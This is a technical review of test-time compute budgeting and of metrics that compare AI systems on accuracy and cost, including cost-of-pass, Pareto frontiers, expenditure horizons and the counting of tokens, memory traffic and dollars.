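When many problems share a fixed budget, money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the value of one more attempt after *k* attempts is *p*(1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) points out that this value is highest for problems of intermediate difficulty. An easy problem is probably solved already, and a nearly impossible one will probably stay unsolved.

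Suppose a program must divide 12 attempts in advance among three problems with success rates per attempt of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. If each attempt goes to the problem where it most raises the chance of a solution, the split is 4, 8 and 0, which solves 1.51 problems on average. An equal split solves 1.29, and a split of 2, 4 and 6, which gives the hardest problem the most attempts, solves 1.10.

Bae tested several published rules that give harder problems more attempts, using stored samples and an average of 16 attempts per problem. He compared their improvement over an equal split with the largest improvement possible. On benchmarks where the model succeeded less than 10% of the time, the best of these rules achieved at most 13% of the possible improvement, even though it used the true success rates. On the easier benchmarks, where fewer attempts are wasted on problems the model has little chance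 of solving, the best rule achieved between half and all of the possible improvement.

With a perfect checker, the program can stop working on a problem once it is solved, so it only has to choose which unsolved problem to try next. Without other information about the problems, the best it can do is cycle through them. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, this solved 14% of MATH problems for Pythia-1.4B, a very weak model. Using a related model's past success rates on the same problems raised this to about 27%.

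Such information is often unavailable. Bae also asked strong language models to judge difficulty from the problem text, but on the Pythia models this added at most 1.7 percentage points. When the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, nearly all the gain from using past success rates disappeared. On an easier set of problems, relying fully on another model's record lowered the share solved by 4.2 percentage points, because some problems got too few attempts. Most of the models are old and small, so these effects may differ in size on current systems.

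Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the shared budget into a price. For each question, they choose the number of votes *b* that maximises

$$\text{accuracy}(b)-\lambda\cdot\text{cost}(b),$$

where λ is the price of computation. This is the net-value rule again, with everything divided by *V*. They prove that average spending cannot rise as λ rises, so a program can adjust λ until spending meets the budget. A small classifier then predicts the best number of votes for a new question from features such as its length.

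On 200 MATH questions with DeepSeek-V3, an older open model, their method reached 56.2% accuracy with an average of 1.87 votes, compared with 51.7% for a fixed two votes. Two votes are a weak baseline because they either agree or tie, so on average they are no more accurate than one. The reported scores also vary by no more than about 0.2 points between random splits of the data. That is far too little for tests on 40 held-out questions, so the scores probably include questions the classifier was trained on.

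*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model chooses reasoning tools and a search method for each problem. The system makes ten runs per problem, and a separate scoring model picks the final answer. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 65.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.2% to 81.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The results for Qwen don't support the claim that adaptive allocation saves computation. The claim rests on a comparison with a fixed method that needed 1.31 × 10¹⁴ operations per problem to reach 81.4%. But another fixed method in the same study, five runs of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reached the same accuracy with 5.93 × 10¹² operations, or 22 times fewer. Two of the baselines also conflict, and the conflict is unexplained. Ten runs with selection by the scoring model reach 72.0% in the main results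 and 81.2% in the comparison of fixed methods, although both start from 71.2% with one run. If the higher figure is right, almost all the gain for Qwen comes from repeated runs and selection.

The case for adaptive allocation is stronger on AIME, where the system scored 13.3% and no fixed method exceeded 10.0%, although that difference is only one problem out of 30.

### Choosing the model and the budget together

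A developer who trains a model can also choose its size. A smaller model costs less per sample, so the same inference budget pays for more attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best combination of *N* parameters, *D* training tokens and *k* samples. They used the standard approximations for computation,

$$6ND\le C_{\text{train}},\qquad 2Nk\le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

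Chinchilla scaling, the usual guide for training, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but assumes the model will answer each question once. With repeated sampling, the best models were much smaller and trained for much longer. The table compares two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, under the same limits. These limits determine each model's number of training tokens and samples.

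| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 | 49.9% |
| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2 | 27.3% |

The smaller, longer-trained models had higher coverage on all eight tasks, although on one of them it rose only from 0.07% to 0.14%. Every model had fewer than a billion parameters. Because the results measure coverage, the advantage may shrink without a good way to select the right answer.

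Roberts and colleagues describe this as a single end-to-end budget, but they set separate limits for training and inference. If the two shared one budget, the best model would also depend on how much people use it. Heavy use would favour a smaller model, which needs less compute per token. If the model processes *T* tokens over its lifetime, total compute is roughly 6*ND* + 2*NT*, so inference uses more than training once *T* exceeds 3*D*. For the 37-million-parameter model, that point is about 345 billion tokens.

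Spending less on training can also raise the total cost. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote during a fellowship at MIRI, compares models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, the models with less training needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those with more needed about 111,000. That is a difference of about 14 times, although Ruiloba Portilla describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. If a token costs the same on both models, training less saves money only if the better-trained model's lifetime inference bill would be less than about 7% of its training cost.

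### What moves the best budget

Cheaper computation doesn't necessarily change the best budget in dollars. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the log-linear curve above rises by ten points at every budget but keeps the same slope. The best budget is still $4.34 when a correct answer is worth $100, but it now buys ten times as much computation and gives 36% accuracy. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index of AI benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though the estimates vary widely with the score and method. A budget set in tokens therefore goes out of date faster than one set in dollars.

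The best budget depends on the mix of tasks. On the log-linear curve, it is proportional to the slope, so it would halve if each tenfold increase in budget added five points of accuracy instead of ten. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the benefit of extra test-time compute varied between benchmarks. It also makes sense to give up sooner when more of the problems are nearly impossible. In the Beta example, lowering α from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the limit from 29 attempts to 9 when a success is worth the cost of 100 attempts.

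The best budget depends partly on the model. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators normally allowed, whereas the scores of many older models had levelled off quickly. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the number of tokens at which scores peaked also generally grew over time. A developer who replaces a model but keeps the old token limit may therefore miss much of the improvement.

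The best budget is lower when waiting also costs the buyer money. If each dollar of computation takes an hour, and each hour of delay costs the buyer $4, then every dollar of computation costs $5 in total, and the best budget for a $100 answer falls from $4.34 to 87 cents. Running attempts in parallel avoids much of this delay. In tests by Bilal and colleagues, ten runs took 10 to 12 times as long as a single direct answer when they ran one after another, but only 1.5 to 2 times as long in parallel. A tight deadline therefore favours several short attempts over one long one, even where the long one would be more accurate for the same money.

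## Which metrics compare systems on accuracy and cost together?

To choose a budget for one system, a buyer needs its accuracy curve and a value for a correct answer. Comparing two systems is harder because their curves may cross. Suppose that systems A and B have these accuracies at a budget of *x* dollars per problem, for budgets from $1 to $10,000:

$$s_A(x)=0.30+0.05\log_{10}x,\qquad s_B(x)=0.10+0.15\log_{10}x.$$

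A is more accurate at low budgets, but B gains three times as much accuracy from each tenfold increase in budget. Both reach 40% at $100.

| Metric | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at $10 | 35% | 25% | A |
| Accuracy at $1,000 | 45% | 55% | B |
| Cost of reaching 35% | $10 | $46 | A |
| Cost of reaching 50% | $10,000 | $464 | B |
| Gain per tenfold increase in budget | 5 points | 15 points | B |
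| Best net value if a correct answer is worth $100 | $29.50 | $15.70 | A |
| Best net value if a correct answer is worth $10,000 | $3,951 | $4,569 | B |

METR's July 2026 review of capability metrics covers all of these options. It notes that the choice of metric hardly matters when accuracy barely changes with spending, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same score. When accuracy keeps rising with spending, the choice can change which system ranks first.

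### Fixing the budget or the score

Most benchmark tables report accuracy $s(\bar x)$ at a single budget $\bar x$. This number is right for a buyer who will spend exactly $\bar x$, but it may mislead anyone else, because one system can lead another by ten points at \$10 and trail it by ten at \$1,000.

Evaluators sometimes choose the budget for reasons unrelated to buyers. METR cites an analysis in which AISI limited agents to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the agents solved too many tasks for AISI to estimate the task length at which they start to fail.

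The reverse approach is to fix a score $\bar s$ and report the lowest spending that reaches it, $s^{-1}(\bar s)$. This works well for tracking how quickly a given capability gets cheaper, but the metric has no finite value for a system that can't reach the score.

Comparing costs at a single target score would be enough if one system were cheaper by the same factor at every score. In the example, A is 4.6 times cheaper at 35%, but B is about 22 times cheaper at 50%. METR thinks real generations of models often differ this way, with newer models gaining most at high budgets.

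### Plateaus and slopes

Some evaluators try to avoid choosing a budget by increasing inference compute until accuracy levels off. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set token limits high enough for success rates to plateau.

Neither A nor B levels off on a logarithmic axis, so an evaluator needs another rule for where the plateau starts. One option is to stop when another $100 adds less than one point of accuracy. That puts A's plateau at $217, where it scores 41.7%, and B's at $651, where it scores 52.2%. Defining a plateau in points per dollar implicitly puts a price on correct answers. This rule values one point at $100, and therefore a correct answer at $10,000, and the two plateaus are the budgets that maximise net value at that price.

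The accuracy gain per tenfold increase in spending describes a log-linear curve well, but it leaves out the starting level. A buyer with $10 who chose by slope would pick B and lose ten points of accuracy. The metric also suits only log-linear curves. If accuracy follows a power law, the elasticity (the percentage rise in accuracy for each 1% rise in spending) is constant instead. B's gain per tenfold increase is constant, but its elasticity falls from 0.26 at $10 to 0.12 at $1,000.

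Muennighoff and colleagues used three measures to compare ways of controlling how long a model reasons. Control is the share of test runs that stay within the token limits. Performance is the highest accuracy at any tested budget. Scaling is the average slope over all pairs of the $n$ tested budgets:

$$\text{Scaling}=\frac{1}{\binom n2}\sum_{a<b}\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a},$$

where $f$ is the accuracy curve. On the 2024 AIME, budget forcing had a Control of 100%, a Scaling of 15 and a Performance of 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt did much worse, with 40%, −24 and 40.0%, because the model could not count its own tokens. The steepest slope, 25, came from simply telling the model to think for a short or a long time. That method's best accuracy was only 36.7%, and its slope came from a single pair of runs.

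Scaling also depends heavily on which budgets the researchers test. If they test B at $10, $100 and $1,000, its Scaling is 0.071 points per dollar, compared with 0.024 for A. If they test B at $100, $1,000 and $10,000, its Scaling falls to 0.007 and B appears to scale worse than A. The comparison is fair only if both systems are tested at the same budgets, and even then the cheapest steps count most. The Performance metric ignores cost.

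A method's accuracy can keep rising without ever reaching 100%, although Muennighoff and colleagues state that it would do so in the limit. In the earlier example of retrying against an imperfect checker, accuracy rose with every attempt but never exceeded 43%.

### Net value, and a utility score that depends on the largest budget

Net value, $V\cdot s(x)-x$, compares each system at its own best budget. In the example, A is the better choice if V, the value of a correct answer, is less than about $2,400, and B is better above that. At that point, the best budget jumps from $52 with A to $157 with B. No V makes a budget between those two the best one, so a buyer who maximises net value would never spend $100, where the curves cross.

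METR suggests a way to express the result as a score instead of a sum of money. The expenditure-adjusted score $\hat s$ is the accuracy that a free system would need to be equally valuable:

$$U(\hat s,0)=\max_{x\ge0}U(s(x),x).$$

Let a system's net value be $U=V\cdot s-x$, where $V$ is the value of a correct answer, $s$ is the system's accuracy and $x$ is its cost. Dividing the system's best net value by $V$ gives the accuracy at which a free system would be equally good. If a correct answer is worth $100, system A at its best budget is as good as a free system that is right 29.5% of the time, and system B is as good as one that is right 15.7% of the time. If a correct answer is worth $10,000, the figures are 39.5% for A and 45.7% for B.

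The utility function can also reflect the preferences of buyers who care most about the last few errors. For a success rate $p$, it can use $-\log_{10}(1-p)$, which counts the "nines" of reliability, so going from 90% to 99% adds as much utility as going from 99% to 99.9%.

All these versions require someone to decide what accuracy is worth. Zhou and colleagues appear to avoid dollars in their version for reasoning tokens:

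$$U_\lambda(t)=\text{Acc}(t)-\lambda\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}.$$

Here $t$ is the token budget, $t_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the experiment, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. The score is flawed because it depends on $t_{\max}$, which has nothing to do with the buyer. With $\lambda=0.5$ and a maximum of 16,000 tokens, 1,000 more tokens must add at least 3.1 points of accuracy to be worthwhile. If the researchers had stopped at 8,000, the same 1,000 tokens would have needed to add 6.3 points.

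The best budget therefore depends on $t_{\max}$. In the published AIME results for R1-32B at $\lambda=0.5$, the best budget in the table is 4,000 tokens when $t_{\max}$ is 16,000 but 2,000 when it is 8,000, even though the model, questions and scores are the same. The paper gives a best budget of about 6,000 tokens for $\lambda=0.5$, which doesn't match its table, where utility is 0.340 at 4,000 tokens and 0.315 at 6,000. Replacing $\lambda/t_{\max}$ with the price of a token divided by the value of a correct answer would remove the dependence on $t_{\max}$ and turn the formula back into net value.

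### Systems that no other system beats

One way to compare systems without deciding how much accuracy is worth is to keep every system that might be someone's best choice. One option dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and strictly better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier. In the example, the frontier follows A up to $100 and B beyond that.

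The frontier rules out bad options but doesn't rank the rest. It can also wrongly exclude a system tested at only one setting. Suppose an evaluator tests A only at $1,000, where it scores 45%, and B only at $464, where it scores 50%. A looks worse on both accuracy and cost, although it is more accurate than B at every budget below $100.

Company announcements often compare models this way. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 doubled Opus 4.8's score on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task. Opus 5 therefore dominates at those settings, but one result per model can't show whether Opus 4.8 is still the better buy at a much smaller budget.

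*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora et al., 2025) plots accuracy against arithmetic operations per question for 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, had the best trade-offs between accuracy and compute. The paper treats the low, medium and high reasoning settings of GPT-OSS as separate entries, which is a sensible way to show part of a model's accuracy-compute curve.

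They also conclude that accuracy saturates as inference compute grows. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different models, each at its default setting. A flat stretch of the resulting accuracy-compute frontier means that models using more compute weren't more accurate than the best of those using less, but it doesn't show whether any one model would have improved with a larger budget.

To track progress over time, Prucs and colleagues score each model's efficiency by dividing its mean accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of its mean operations per question. However, the ranking can depend on the unit used to count operations. A model with 60% accuracy at $10^{14}$ operations scores 60/14, or 4.29, and one with 70% at $10^{16}$ scores 70/16, or 4.38, so the second model ranks higher. Counting in trillions of operations instead gives scores of 60/2 = 30 and 70/4 = 17.5, so the first model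 ranks higher. Changing the unit subtracts a constant from every logarithm, which changes the ratios between them.

### The price of a correct answer, with an expert in reserve

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the expected cost of getting one correct answer to a particular problem. If one attempt by model $m$ on problem $p$ costs $C_m(p)$ and succeeds with probability $R_m(p)$, the cost-of-pass is

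$$v(m,p)=\frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}.$$

It is infinite for a problem the model can't solve, so they add a human expert who always succeeds at a known price. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest cost available from any model or from the expert:

$$V_p=\min\left\{\min_m v(m,p),\;C_{\text{expert}}(p)\right\}.$$

A benchmark's cost-of-pass is the average over its problems. It can differ greatly from cost per success because it includes the cost of retrying every problem until it is solved. In the earlier mixture of problems with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, one $1 attempt per problem gave a cost per success of $3.92. The cost-of-pass is $2 for an easy problem and $100 for a hard one, or $51 on average. If an expert charges $20 per problem, the hard problems would go to the expert, and the average would fall to $11.

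The researchers ran each of ten models from 2024 and early 2025 eight times per question, with up to 128 questions per benchmark. The table gives the average cost per question when one model and the expert are available, for the best model of each type.

| Benchmark | Expert alone | Best cheap model | Best large model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | $3.50 | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
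| MATH-500 | $12 | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | $20 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |
| GPQA Diamond | $58 | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |

On two-digit addition, which nearly every model gets right, the cheapest models were the best value. Reasoning models cost more per token, but their results on competition mathematics easily justified the price. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost, meaning the lowest cost across all available models, fell toward a fitted floor. The part above that floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME.

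Most of the money in the lower rows goes to the expert. A model's attempt costs on average between a fraction of a cent and about 50 cents, while a question that the model never solves in eight tries costs the full expert price. The $18.58 for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA is what an expert would charge for 41 of the 128 questions, averaged over all 128. On the harder benchmarks, the metric is therefore close to the expert's price multiplied by the share of questions that the model fails to solve in eight tries.

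Frontier cost rewards lucky guesses, as coverage does, and the savings it shows can't be achieved without the answer key. Llama-3.1-8B was right on only 17.9% of its GPQA attempts, worse than random guessing among four options, yet it appears to cut the cost of an answer by two thirds. A program that guesses at random would get a question right at least once in eight tries 90% of the time, and its frontier cost would be about $5.80, lower than that of any of the ten models.

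Erol and colleagues also found that majority voting with three or four votes reduced the frontier cost by 0% on all six benchmarks. They conclude that voting rarely justifies its cost, but this result follows from the definition. A vote can return the right answer only if at least one of its $k$ samples is right, and the probability of that is at most $kp$, where $p$ is the success rate of one sample. If a sample costs $c$, the cost-of-pass of a vote is therefore at least

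$$\frac{kc}{kp}=\frac cp,$$

which is the cost-of-pass of a single sample. Voting can never win on this metric. Its purpose is to choose an answer when no checker is available, whereas cost-of-pass assumes that the buyer can recognise a right answer and stop.

Some other techniques did reduce the frontier cost. TALE-EP, which has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs and then try to keep to that number, cut it by 66.6% on GSM8K and 50% on GPQA. The GPQA result may depend on very few questions, because the six models in this comparison made a total of 48 attempts at each question and so can have left few questions for the expert.

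METR describes an alternative from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, that charges for checking. The model makes one attempt, an expert reviews it, and the expert does the job if the attempt isn't good enough. If the attempt succeeds with probability $w$, the expected cost is

$$C_{\text{model}}+C_{\text{review}}+(1-w)\,C_{\text{expert}}.$$

Suppose an expert charges $58 for a job, and a system's attempt costs $1, takes $10 to review and succeeds half the time. Trying the system first and hiring the expert only if it fails costs $40 on average. If the review costs $30, the average rises to $60, and hiring the expert from the start is cheaper. This example assumes the reviewer catches every error.

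### Using people as the yardstick

A score of 40% on one benchmark is little help in predicting performance on another. Comparing systems with people gives a unit, such as hours of skilled work, that might carry over to new tasks. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon from Kwa and colleagues. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the agent has a 50% success rate.

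The time horizon calculation uses only whether the agent passed or failed each task and doesn't specify a budget, so two agents can have the same time horizon even if one costs 50 times as much to run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are "cleaner" than real jobs, which often involve other people and goals that no program can score.

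An evaluator with a full human curve $s_H(x)$ can compare people and agents at the same cost. Suppose an expert charges $1,000 per problem and always solves it. A buyer with *x* dollars per problem can send a fraction *x*/1,000 of the problems to the expert, so $s_H(x)=x/1{,}000$. The table shows four metrics for A and B.

| Metric | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spending equivalent to $10 on the system | $s_H^{-1}(s(10))$ | $350 | $250 |
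| Human cost divided by system cost at 35% accuracy | $s_H^{-1}(0.35)/s^{-1}(0.35)$ | 35 | 7.5 |
| Expenditure horizon | $\sup\{x:s(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$ | $432 | $506 |
| Largest saving | $\max_x\{s_H^{-1}(s(x))-x\}$ | $345 | $307 |

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the system still does at least as well as people who have the same money. The saving is the most a buyer can gain by using the system instead of paying people to reach some level of accuracy. Here B has the longer horizon, but A saves more. A buyer gets these savings by spending $22 on A or $65 on B. The horizon depends on where the system's advantage over people ends, which may be far beyond the budget at which that advantage is largest.

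When the human curve is a straight line, the saving equals net value with each correct answer valued at the expert's price. The saving is a good metric for a buyer who would otherwise pay people to do the work, but not for one to whom the result is worth less than people would charge, because that buyer would never have hired them.

### An expenditure horizon for faster training

METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon to measure how well agents do AI research. It tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

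To estimate the human curve, the researchers interviewed two leading contributors, who had put about 140 hours into six improvements that together cut training time by 9.8%. They also had a language model estimate the work behind other records. They settled on roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This rate stayed surprisingly stable as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

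They then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Computing time for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Because training times vary by chance, the researchers reran each claimed improvement more than 40 times, and the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adding to the public code. One rejected change, which froze part of the model once it had almost reached the target, was too specific to this contest. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading data, which the agent found by timing the steps of its training runs.

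Even if an agent can beat people with the first $1,000, running it ten times won't produce ten times the gain. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, leaving none for a second run, while people work more slowly but can reach higher. An agent will also have a shorter horizon on a problem that other agents have already worked on, and at least one earlier speedrun record was AI-generated.

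The horizon is sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved, although the two models swap places in the top row. Once an agent has stopped improving, its horizon roughly equals its total speedup multiplied by the human price of 1%, so raising that price fourfold multiplies both horizons by a little over four. The $14,400 figure is larger than what any agent spent, so it holds only if further spending on Opus 4.8 would have achieved nothing.

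These horizons are small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human work that went into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it. The result doesn't cover people working with agents, who may do better than people or agents alone. It is also out of date because, as The Decoder points out, the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which were all available soon afterwards.

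If agents improve enough to beat people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the horizon will be infinite, making the metric useless. The ratio of human cost to agent cost at a fixed score would still work.

### Are agents doing larger tasks or giving worse value?

Whether agents are becoming uneconomic depends on how their costs compare with people's. In the METR data that Ord analysed, a software engineer cost $120 an hour. Per hour of human work, GPT-5 cost about $13 on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 on its longest tasks, which were about an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks. If so, practical use would fall further behind the published trend in time horizons.

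Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that total cost can rise either because agents do larger tasks or because they spend more relative to what a human would cost. If an agent spends $4 on a one-hour task and its successor spends $32 on an eight-hour task, both cost about 3% as much as a human engineer doing the same work. Progress of this kind could continue without making agents uneconomic. If the successor instead spent $400, it would cost 42% as much as the engineer, leaving little room for another such increase before the agent cost more than the engineer. Greenblatt would call only the second case "inference scaling".

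He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of progress occurred.

Dividing Ord's hourly cost by the engineer's hourly wage gives the fraction of human cost that Greenblatt uses, so the two agree on the metric and disagree about the data. Ord replied that the curves for newer and older OpenAI models crossed on METR's charts, so each was cheaper for some task lengths. He also noted that the budget with the lowest hourly cost could rise from one model to the next, even when the newer model was better at every budget.

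Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what an agent had achieved when the evaluator cut it off partway through a longer run, not the best performance available at each budget. An agent that leaves part of the work until its budget has almost run out, as GPT-5 did, will look much worse at low budgets than if it had planned for them. Ord accepted this point. It weakens his evidence considerably, because underestimating what agents can do on low budgets makes their hourly cost look too high.

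Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. This is compatible with Ord's concern, because the newest performance can cost more per hour than any before it even as the price of last year's performance falls sharply. A buyer who is happy with last year's performance benefits from the falling price, but a forecaster who wants to know when agents will replace engineers on week-long projects has to consider both trends. To settle the question, evaluators would have to tell agents their budget in advance, test them at several budgets, and compare the cost with what people would charge for the same tasks.

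## How should the accuracy curve and its cost be measured?

All the metrics in the last section require a known cost for each system, but the evaluator has to decide what to count, and that decision can change which method looks better. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares majority voting with a verifier that checks mathematical solutions step by step. The verifier uses an average of 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem. Each sample for the vote uses 5,284 output tokens and 795 input tokens. A fair test gives both methods the same budget, but the number of votes that fit within it depends on the unit used to measure the budget.

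| Unit | Votes for the price of the verifier |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | 8 |
| Input and output tokens | 19 |
| Dollars, if input tokens cost a fifth as much as output tokens | 11 |

The paper uses the first two matches. The third is a simple calculation, assuming that both methods pay the same prices per token.

### What each unit leaves out

Counting samples works for comparing two budgets of the same method and model. It doesn't work across methods, because one sample can be a short answer or an agent run of ten million tokens. Counting total tokens accounts for this difference, but it counts a token from a tiny model the same as one from a huge model.

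Counting arithmetic operations takes model size into account, because processing *T* tokens with a model of *P* parameters takes about 2*PT* operations. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) adds the verifier's parameters to the generator's in this formula. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier reads everything that a generator of the same size writes, it doubles the operations, so the method saves computation only if it more than halves the number of tokens. A probe with 19 million parameters, which the paper also considers, would add less than 0.3% to the generator's operations.

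Verifiers that write out their own reasoning use far more compute. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out, checking each of *N* answers *M* times takes *N*(1 + *M*) long generations. Checking 32 answers four times each takes 160 generations, so the fair comparison is with a vote among 160 answers rather than 32.

Sequential tokens are a rough guide to waiting time, but they leave out time spent on scoring and tools. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, give tokens and seconds separate prices:

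$$U=\text{accuracy}-\lambda_T\cdot\text{tokens}-\lambda_L\cdot\text{seconds}.$$

Voting and best-of-N can generate all their answers at once, while beam search has to score its partial solutions at every step before it continues. In their tests on mathematics problems, a program that chose the method for each question often picked beam search when the penalties on tokens and seconds were both low, and switched to lighter methods as either penalty rose. However, their token count covers only text from the generator, which has 1.5 billion parameters, so the work of the 7-billion-parameter scoring model is included in the seconds but not in the tokens.

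### Memory traffic and the best model size

Counting operations can also make small models look too cheap, as Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue. For every new token, a model reads stored data about all the earlier ones, called the KV cache. Loading this data from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. For one answer of *L* tokens to a short prompt, their cost formula is roughly

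$$2PL+(r+I)\,D\,L^2.$$

Here *D* is the size of the cache per token, and *r* is a constant for the arithmetic done on it. *I* converts memory traffic into operations, using the ratio of the chip's computing speed to its memory speed. The first term grows in proportion to the length of the answer, and the second grows with the square of that length. They estimate that the second term is 10 to 1,000 times larger once an answer exceeds about 4,000 tokens.

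This affects small models more because their caches are large for their size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the number of parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. By the usual count, 8,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter model take about as many operations as 24,000 from a 4-billion-parameter one. When the cache dominates, two answers use the same budget if they have the same *DL*², where *D* is the cache size per token and *L* is the number of tokens. The larger model's cache is about 1.35 times the size of the smaller one's, so the same budget covers only 8,000 × √1.35, or about 9,300, tokens from the smaller model.

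Counting memory as well as operations changed the best choices on the 2024 AIME. When the researchers counted only operations, models of every size were the best choice at some budget, and sampling a small model many times reached high coverage with the fewest operations. When they included memory, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at accuracies below 40%. For someone using a smaller Qwen3 model, it is therefore better to move up to 14 billion parameters before adding longer reasoning or more samples. Including memory when choosing a setup achieved the same accuracy with as little as a third of the resources.

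In their case for small, heavily trained models, described earlier, Roberts and colleagues count only operations, not memory. Memory probably matters less for their tasks, such as predicting the last word of a passage, because the answers are very short. It would matter much more if the models had to reason at length.

The 14-billion threshold varies between model families, and was 7 billion for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The formula also assumes a cloud service that handles many requests together, so they share the work of loading the model's parameters. On a personal computer, that loading can be most of the work, which favours small models. Sparse attention, in which a model reads only part of its cache at each step, also makes small models more competitive.

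### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) calculates the cost of a run as

$$C=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}}-N_{\text{cached}})+p_{\text{cached}}N_{\text{cached}}+p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}}{10^6},$$

where each *N* is a number of tokens and each *p* a price per million. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier call. In *DuoCook* (2026), the list prices for GPT-6 Astra are $10 for fresh input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Take the agent described earlier, which rereads a 100,000-token history at each of 100 steps. Its ten million input tokens would cost $100 if they were all fresh and about $10 if nearly all came from the cache. If it wrote 300 tokens per step, its output would cost only $1.50.

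Ranking systems by tokens can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by dollars. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a comparison of AI agents, the cheapest configuration read 2.6 times as many prompt tokens as OpenAI's Astra on its medium setting, for about 2% of the cost. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 read fewer prompt tokens than Opus 5.5 but cost more. Its prices were 2.5 times as high, and charges for storing text in the cache made up 74% of its cost.

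List prices don't reliably predict actual costs. Providers charge for hidden reasoning at the output rate, and in the tests for *Switchcraft* (2026) this made GPT-5-nano much more expensive per query than its list price suggests. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites another study from the same year, in which the model with the lower list price actually cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

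Logged token counts and costs can also be misleading. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) reports output tokens only for the final round of a run with tools, so text the model wrote in earlier rounds appears as input. *AppSci-Bench* recalculates its costs from token counts because the dollar amounts in its logs left out some model calls. For one Qwen model, *DuoCook* uses the actual bill instead, because the service sometimes sent requests to providers that charged more than the list price.

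The total cost should include retries, failed runs and tools. In METR's speedrun experiment, computing time for the agents' own tests made up most of the cost, and a token count would have missed it. McFadyen and colleagues leave all tokens used by models that judge answers out of their curves. That is right for a judge that only grades the results, because a user wouldn't run it. But another judge ended runs in which the model kept submitting the same answer, and a user who wanted to end runs this way would have to pay for that judge. McFadyen and colleagues also reran any run in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes, so their curves don't show what such failures would cost a user.

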